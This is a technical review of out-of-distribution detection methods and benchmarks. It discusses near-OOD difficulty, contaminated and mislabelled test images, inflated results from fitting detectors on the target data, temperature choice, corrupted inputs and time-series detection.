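OpenOOD's near-OOD figure for ImageNet is the average of two very different test sets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes that are close in meaning to ImageNet's own, and NINCO has 5,879 images that people selected by hand. Ding and colleagues report the AUROC of the softmax score on each set, in per cent:

| Training | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
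|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.09 | 79.95 | 88.41 | 82.43 | 84.86 |
| LogitNorm | 67.50 | 81.73 | 94.57 | 89.30 | 90.75 |
| ELogitNorm | 70.52 | 83.24 | 96.15 | 91.46 | 91.97 |

Both methods improved detection on NINCO and made it worse on SSB-hard. The relative Mahalanobis distance with normalised features, which needs no retraining, showed the same pattern on Swin-T. Compared with softmax, it lowered FPR95 from 61.21% to 51.10% on NINCO and from 37.31% to 12.11% on iNaturalist, but raised it from 80.90% to 84.05% on SSB-hard.

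One possible explanation is that these scores mainly measure whether an image contains the patterns of the known classes. An unfamiliar dog breed contains nearly all the patterns of the known breeds, so its feature vector is long and has a high cosine similarity with several prototypes. An ordinary network's softmax score may still fall because the network splits the probability among several known breeds.

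Normalisation involves a trade-off between near and far data in some tests but not others. Lee and Kang (2026) compared post-hoc detectors on 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures in *Dataset identity, not novelty*. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ had a higher average AUROC than softmax on both near-OOD data (79.93% against 77.17%) and far-OOD data (92.28% against 85.24%). On CIFAR-100, it was better on far-OOD data (81.23% against 74.95%) but worse on near-OOD data (75.38% against 78.06%).

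Near-OOD data are also harder for newer vision-language detectors. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) has an AUROC of 99.71% on iNaturalist but averages 82.20% on the near-OOD datasets SSB-hard and NINCO.

### Test images that show known classes

Part of the error on some test sets comes from mislabelled images, which count as errors when a detector correctly accepts them. An "unfamiliar" class can overlap with a known one, or a photograph of something unfamiliar can also show a known object. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that more than half of the images in some widely used test sets for ImageNet contained an object from an ImageNet class.

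Such images limit the measured results in the same way as unfamiliar images with familiar features. If they make up half of a test set, the measured AUROC lies halfway between the true value and 50%. A perfect detector then gets 75% and one whose true AUROC is 80% gets 65%, so contamination halves the gap between them. Under this simple model, contamination can't reverse the order of two detectors, so it does not explain why LogitNorm gains on NINCO and loses on SSB-hard. The order could reverse if the known objects are small or partly hidden and detectors differ in how they score them.

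Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO to avoid this problem and had people inspect every image. They also checked samples from 11 older test sets. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) combined the clean images from these samples into one set of 2,715. With EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, and the best of 21 detectors for each set, FPR95 was 12.2% on the clean images and averaged 22.6% over the 11 full datasets. The two figures weight the datasets differently, but contamination probably accounts for much of the gap.

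The same experiment independently tested Mahalanobis++, which was the best of the 21 detectors on NINCO, with an FPR95 of 16.9%. Müller and Hein, who created Mahalanobis++, also helped create NINCO.

### Unfamiliar images inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a much harder test from mislabelled ImageNet images. A recent project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without an ImageNet class. Annotators examined these with the help of reverse image search, descriptions from a language model and pictures of similar known classes. They confirmed that 655 belonged to no known class, found a known class in 962 and excluded 980 they could not decide on. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

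On these images, EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 65.0%, nearly four times its rate on NINCO. The lowest FPR95 among eight ImageNet classifiers was 64.4%, achieved with the normalised relative Mahalanobis distance. Normalised Mahalanobis scores had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight classifiers, but they beat the next-best detector by only 2.1 points on ResNet-50 and 2.8 on DINOv3. With 655 images, each rate has a margin of error of up to 3.9 points.

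These images were bound to be difficult, because people had already mistaken them for known classes. ImageNet's training images were labelled in a similar way and probably contain similar mistakes. If some Denison barbs are labelled as electric rays there, the network has learned to treat them as a known class.

Vision-language models did better once the detector had suitable names to compare the images with. With SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, changing only the labels that NegLabel adds for things outside the known classes had these effects:

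| Additional labels | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| 5,000 WordNet words unlike the known classes | 68.9 |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, from a language model | 51.3 |
| The correct names of the 522 unfamiliar classes | 6.0 |

A real detector could not be given the correct names in advance. But the 6.0% shows that the features separate most of these images from the known classes, and that the main difficulty is finding the right directions to compare their features with.

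### Learning to recognise a dataset

Several detectors use examples of unfamiliar data, either to train the network or to fit the score. One of them, Outlier Exposure, trains the network to be unconfident on such examples. In OpenOOD, it reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.30% on CIFAR-100, 8 points above ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the unfamiliar examples used in training and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Their classes did not overlap, but both sets of images came from ImageNet.

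Lee and Kang measured how much of such a gain disappears on a new source of unfamiliar data. For example, they fitted a detector on familiar images and half of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and tested it on the other half. They then fitted the same kind of detector on the other unfamiliar datasets and tested it on the same SVHN images. They call the difference in AUROC between the two tests the inflation and average it over all the datasets.

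For comparison they needed a detector with nothing to fit, so they introduced VarRatio. It starts from the Mahalanobis++ distances d_c to all the classes and computes

S(x) = log min d_c(x) − log Var(d_c(x)),

where a high score marks an input as unfamiliar. MahaVar uses the same two quantities but needs a constant α to weight the variance. Take the earlier example, in which a familiar image has distances of 4, 10, 10 and 10 and an unfamiliar one has 4, 6, 6 and 8. The variances are 6.75 and 2, so the scores are −0.52 and 0.69. Doubling every distance lowers both scores by log 2 and leaves the order unchanged. In MahaVar the same change doubles the distance term and quadruples the variance term, so α would have to change as well.

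The table gives average AUROC in per cent. "Reported" results follow the usual protocol, and "unseen" results are those where the fit uses only other datasets.

| What the detector fits | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, unseen | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 80.84 | 80.84 | 89.13 | 89.13 |
| α, chosen on the target dataset | 82.28 | 80.75 | 89.91 | 89.39 |
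| α, chosen on the validation dataset | 80.74 | 80.73 | 89.40 | 89.41 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary numbers | 85.23 | 80.42 | 92.09 | 90.15 |
| Neural network on the same 13 numbers | 87.62 | 79.77 | 93.37 | 89.84 |
| Linear fit on whitened normalised features | 94.51 | 74.70 | 98.91 | 91.65 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear fit on features seems to beat VarRatio by almost 14 points under the usual protocol, but it is 6 points worse on unseen datasets, where its FPR95 rises from 26.20% to 79.84%. On ImageNet, the fit still beats VarRatio by 2.5 points on unseen datasets, so only a quarter of the reported gain is real.

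Ordinary overfitting does not explain the loss, because the detector is not fitted to the test images. The number of fitted parameters is not the main cause either. The neural network has about 140,000 parameters and the linear fit on ImageNet features has only about 1,000, yet the linear fit has twice the inflation.

It matters more whether the detector can tell which known class an image is near. If house numbers often land near the class "clock", a detector fitted on them can learn to flag anything near "clock". That helps it detect other house numbers but not scenery. To test this, Lee and Kang fitted one detector on the list of distances to all classes and another on the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. On CIFAR-100, inflation was 16.83 points for the unsorted list and 6.83 for the sorted one. On ImageNet, it was 8.33 and 3.11.

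A formula for linear detectors explains the difference. Let Δ be the vector from the mean of the familiar data to the mean of the target dataset, measured in units of the data's own spread. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average of such vectors for the datasets used in the fit. The loss of separation on the target dataset is then

‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ).

The average cosine was 0.910 for inputs that hide the class and 0.418 for inputs that reveal it. A dataset at a distance of 3 would therefore lose 0.27 units of separation in the first case and 1.75 in the second. Over 274 combinations of ImageNet network and input, the losses the formula predicted had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

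VarRatio is also a strong detector. It had a higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 networks. But on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, it reached 76.54%, below softmax's 78.06%.

### What this means for choosing a temperature

A temperature used only in the detection score is a single constant, like α. Choosing α on the target dataset inflated AUROC by 1.53 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.52 on ImageNet, whereas choosing it on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset caused no measurable inflation. Lee and Kang did not test temperatures, but it is sensible to choose one value on validation data in the same way and use it for every test. Tuning the temperature separately for each unfamiliar dataset, as Liang and colleagues did for ODIN, is likely to make a detector look better than it is.

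The validation data should also come from a different source than the test data. Lee and Kang's experiment did not fully meet this condition, because its validation datasets, Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100 and OpenImage-O for ImageNet, are also among the test sets. Fitting a separate temperature for each class would be riskier than choosing one for all classes, because it would let the detector respond to particular classes.

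The training temperature, by contrast, affects every weight in the network. In the PALM paper, halving or doubling it made the method perform much worse. With a method this sensitive, choosing the temperature on the test data could account for much of its apparent advantage.

Another option is to choose the constant without any unfamiliar data. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, hold out some known classes and treat them as unfamiliar. They tuned ReAct this way on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and got an average AUROC between 86.14% and 86.66% whether they held out 50 classes or 250. When Lee and Kang used the procedure to choose α on CIFAR-100, the chosen value varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes they held out, and the result was worse than VarRatio.

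### Familiar objects in poor conditions

The tests above use familiar images taken under conditions similar to those of the training data. OpenOOD also has a version that adds corrupted photographs, newly collected ImageNet photographs and artistic renditions to the familiar test images. A good detector should accept these, since they still show known classes. On ImageNet-1K, the softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD data and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD data, and most of the other detectors lost more than 10 points on near-OOD data.

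*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to both familiar and unfamiliar images. Detectors that rely on stored training features or their statistics, such as kNN and the Mahalanobis distance, fell to an AUROC of about 50% on ImageNet, probably because corruption moves the features of known classes away from where they were in training. The two groups were still well separated along the direction from the average unfamiliar feature to the average familiar one, although finding that direction exactly requires knowing which images are unfamiliar.

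Their method, DART, estimates this direction during use. It keeps two moving averages, one of features it classifies as familiar and one of features it classifies as unfamiliar, and scores each new image by its relative distance to the two. On corrupted ImageNet data, its AUROC was at least 9 points higher than that of any other detector they tested. The main experiments used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images in every batch, which makes both averages easy to estimate, but unfamiliar inputs would often be much rarer in practice.

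### Time series

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested hyperspherical methods on recordings such as heartbeats, movements and sounds. They used 158 datasets from two archives: UCR, whose recordings contain a single signal, and UEA, whose recordings contain several. Each dataset served in turn as the familiar data and the others as unfamiliar. Near-OOD datasets contain the same type of signal as the familiar data. Average near-OOD AUROC, in per cent, was:

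| Method | UCR | UEA |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax | 54.45 | 55.19 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 91.90 | 87.56 |
| CIDER | 92.78 | 92.74 |
| KNN+ | 93.14 | 91.62 |
| SSD+ with the Mahalanobis++ score | 93.83 | 93.44 |
| HyperTF | 93.94 | 97.76 |

HyperTF is the paper's own method, so the paper is an independent test of CIDER, KNN+ and SSD+ but not of HyperTF. HyperTF analyses each recording both as a sequence over time and as a set of frequencies, and compares both results with the same class prototypes.

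All the hyperspherical methods did far better than softmax, and on UEA they beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance by 4 to 10 points. These results are more favourable than those on near-OOD images, but the tests may be easier. Two heartbeat datasets can differ in recording device and signal processing, so a detector may respond to these differences rather than to the new classes.

Lunardi and colleagues also measured the effect of training with cosines alone. On UEA, replacing ordinary logits with cosines to class prototypes raised the near-OOD AUROC of kNN from 85.80% to 92.86%. Mahalanobis++ improved less, from 93.49% to 94.58%, but even on the ordinary network it did better than kNN did after cosine training. In a later version of the model, adding CIDER's loss for spreading the prototypes apart lowered kNN's near-OOD AUROC from 95.69% to 93.78%.
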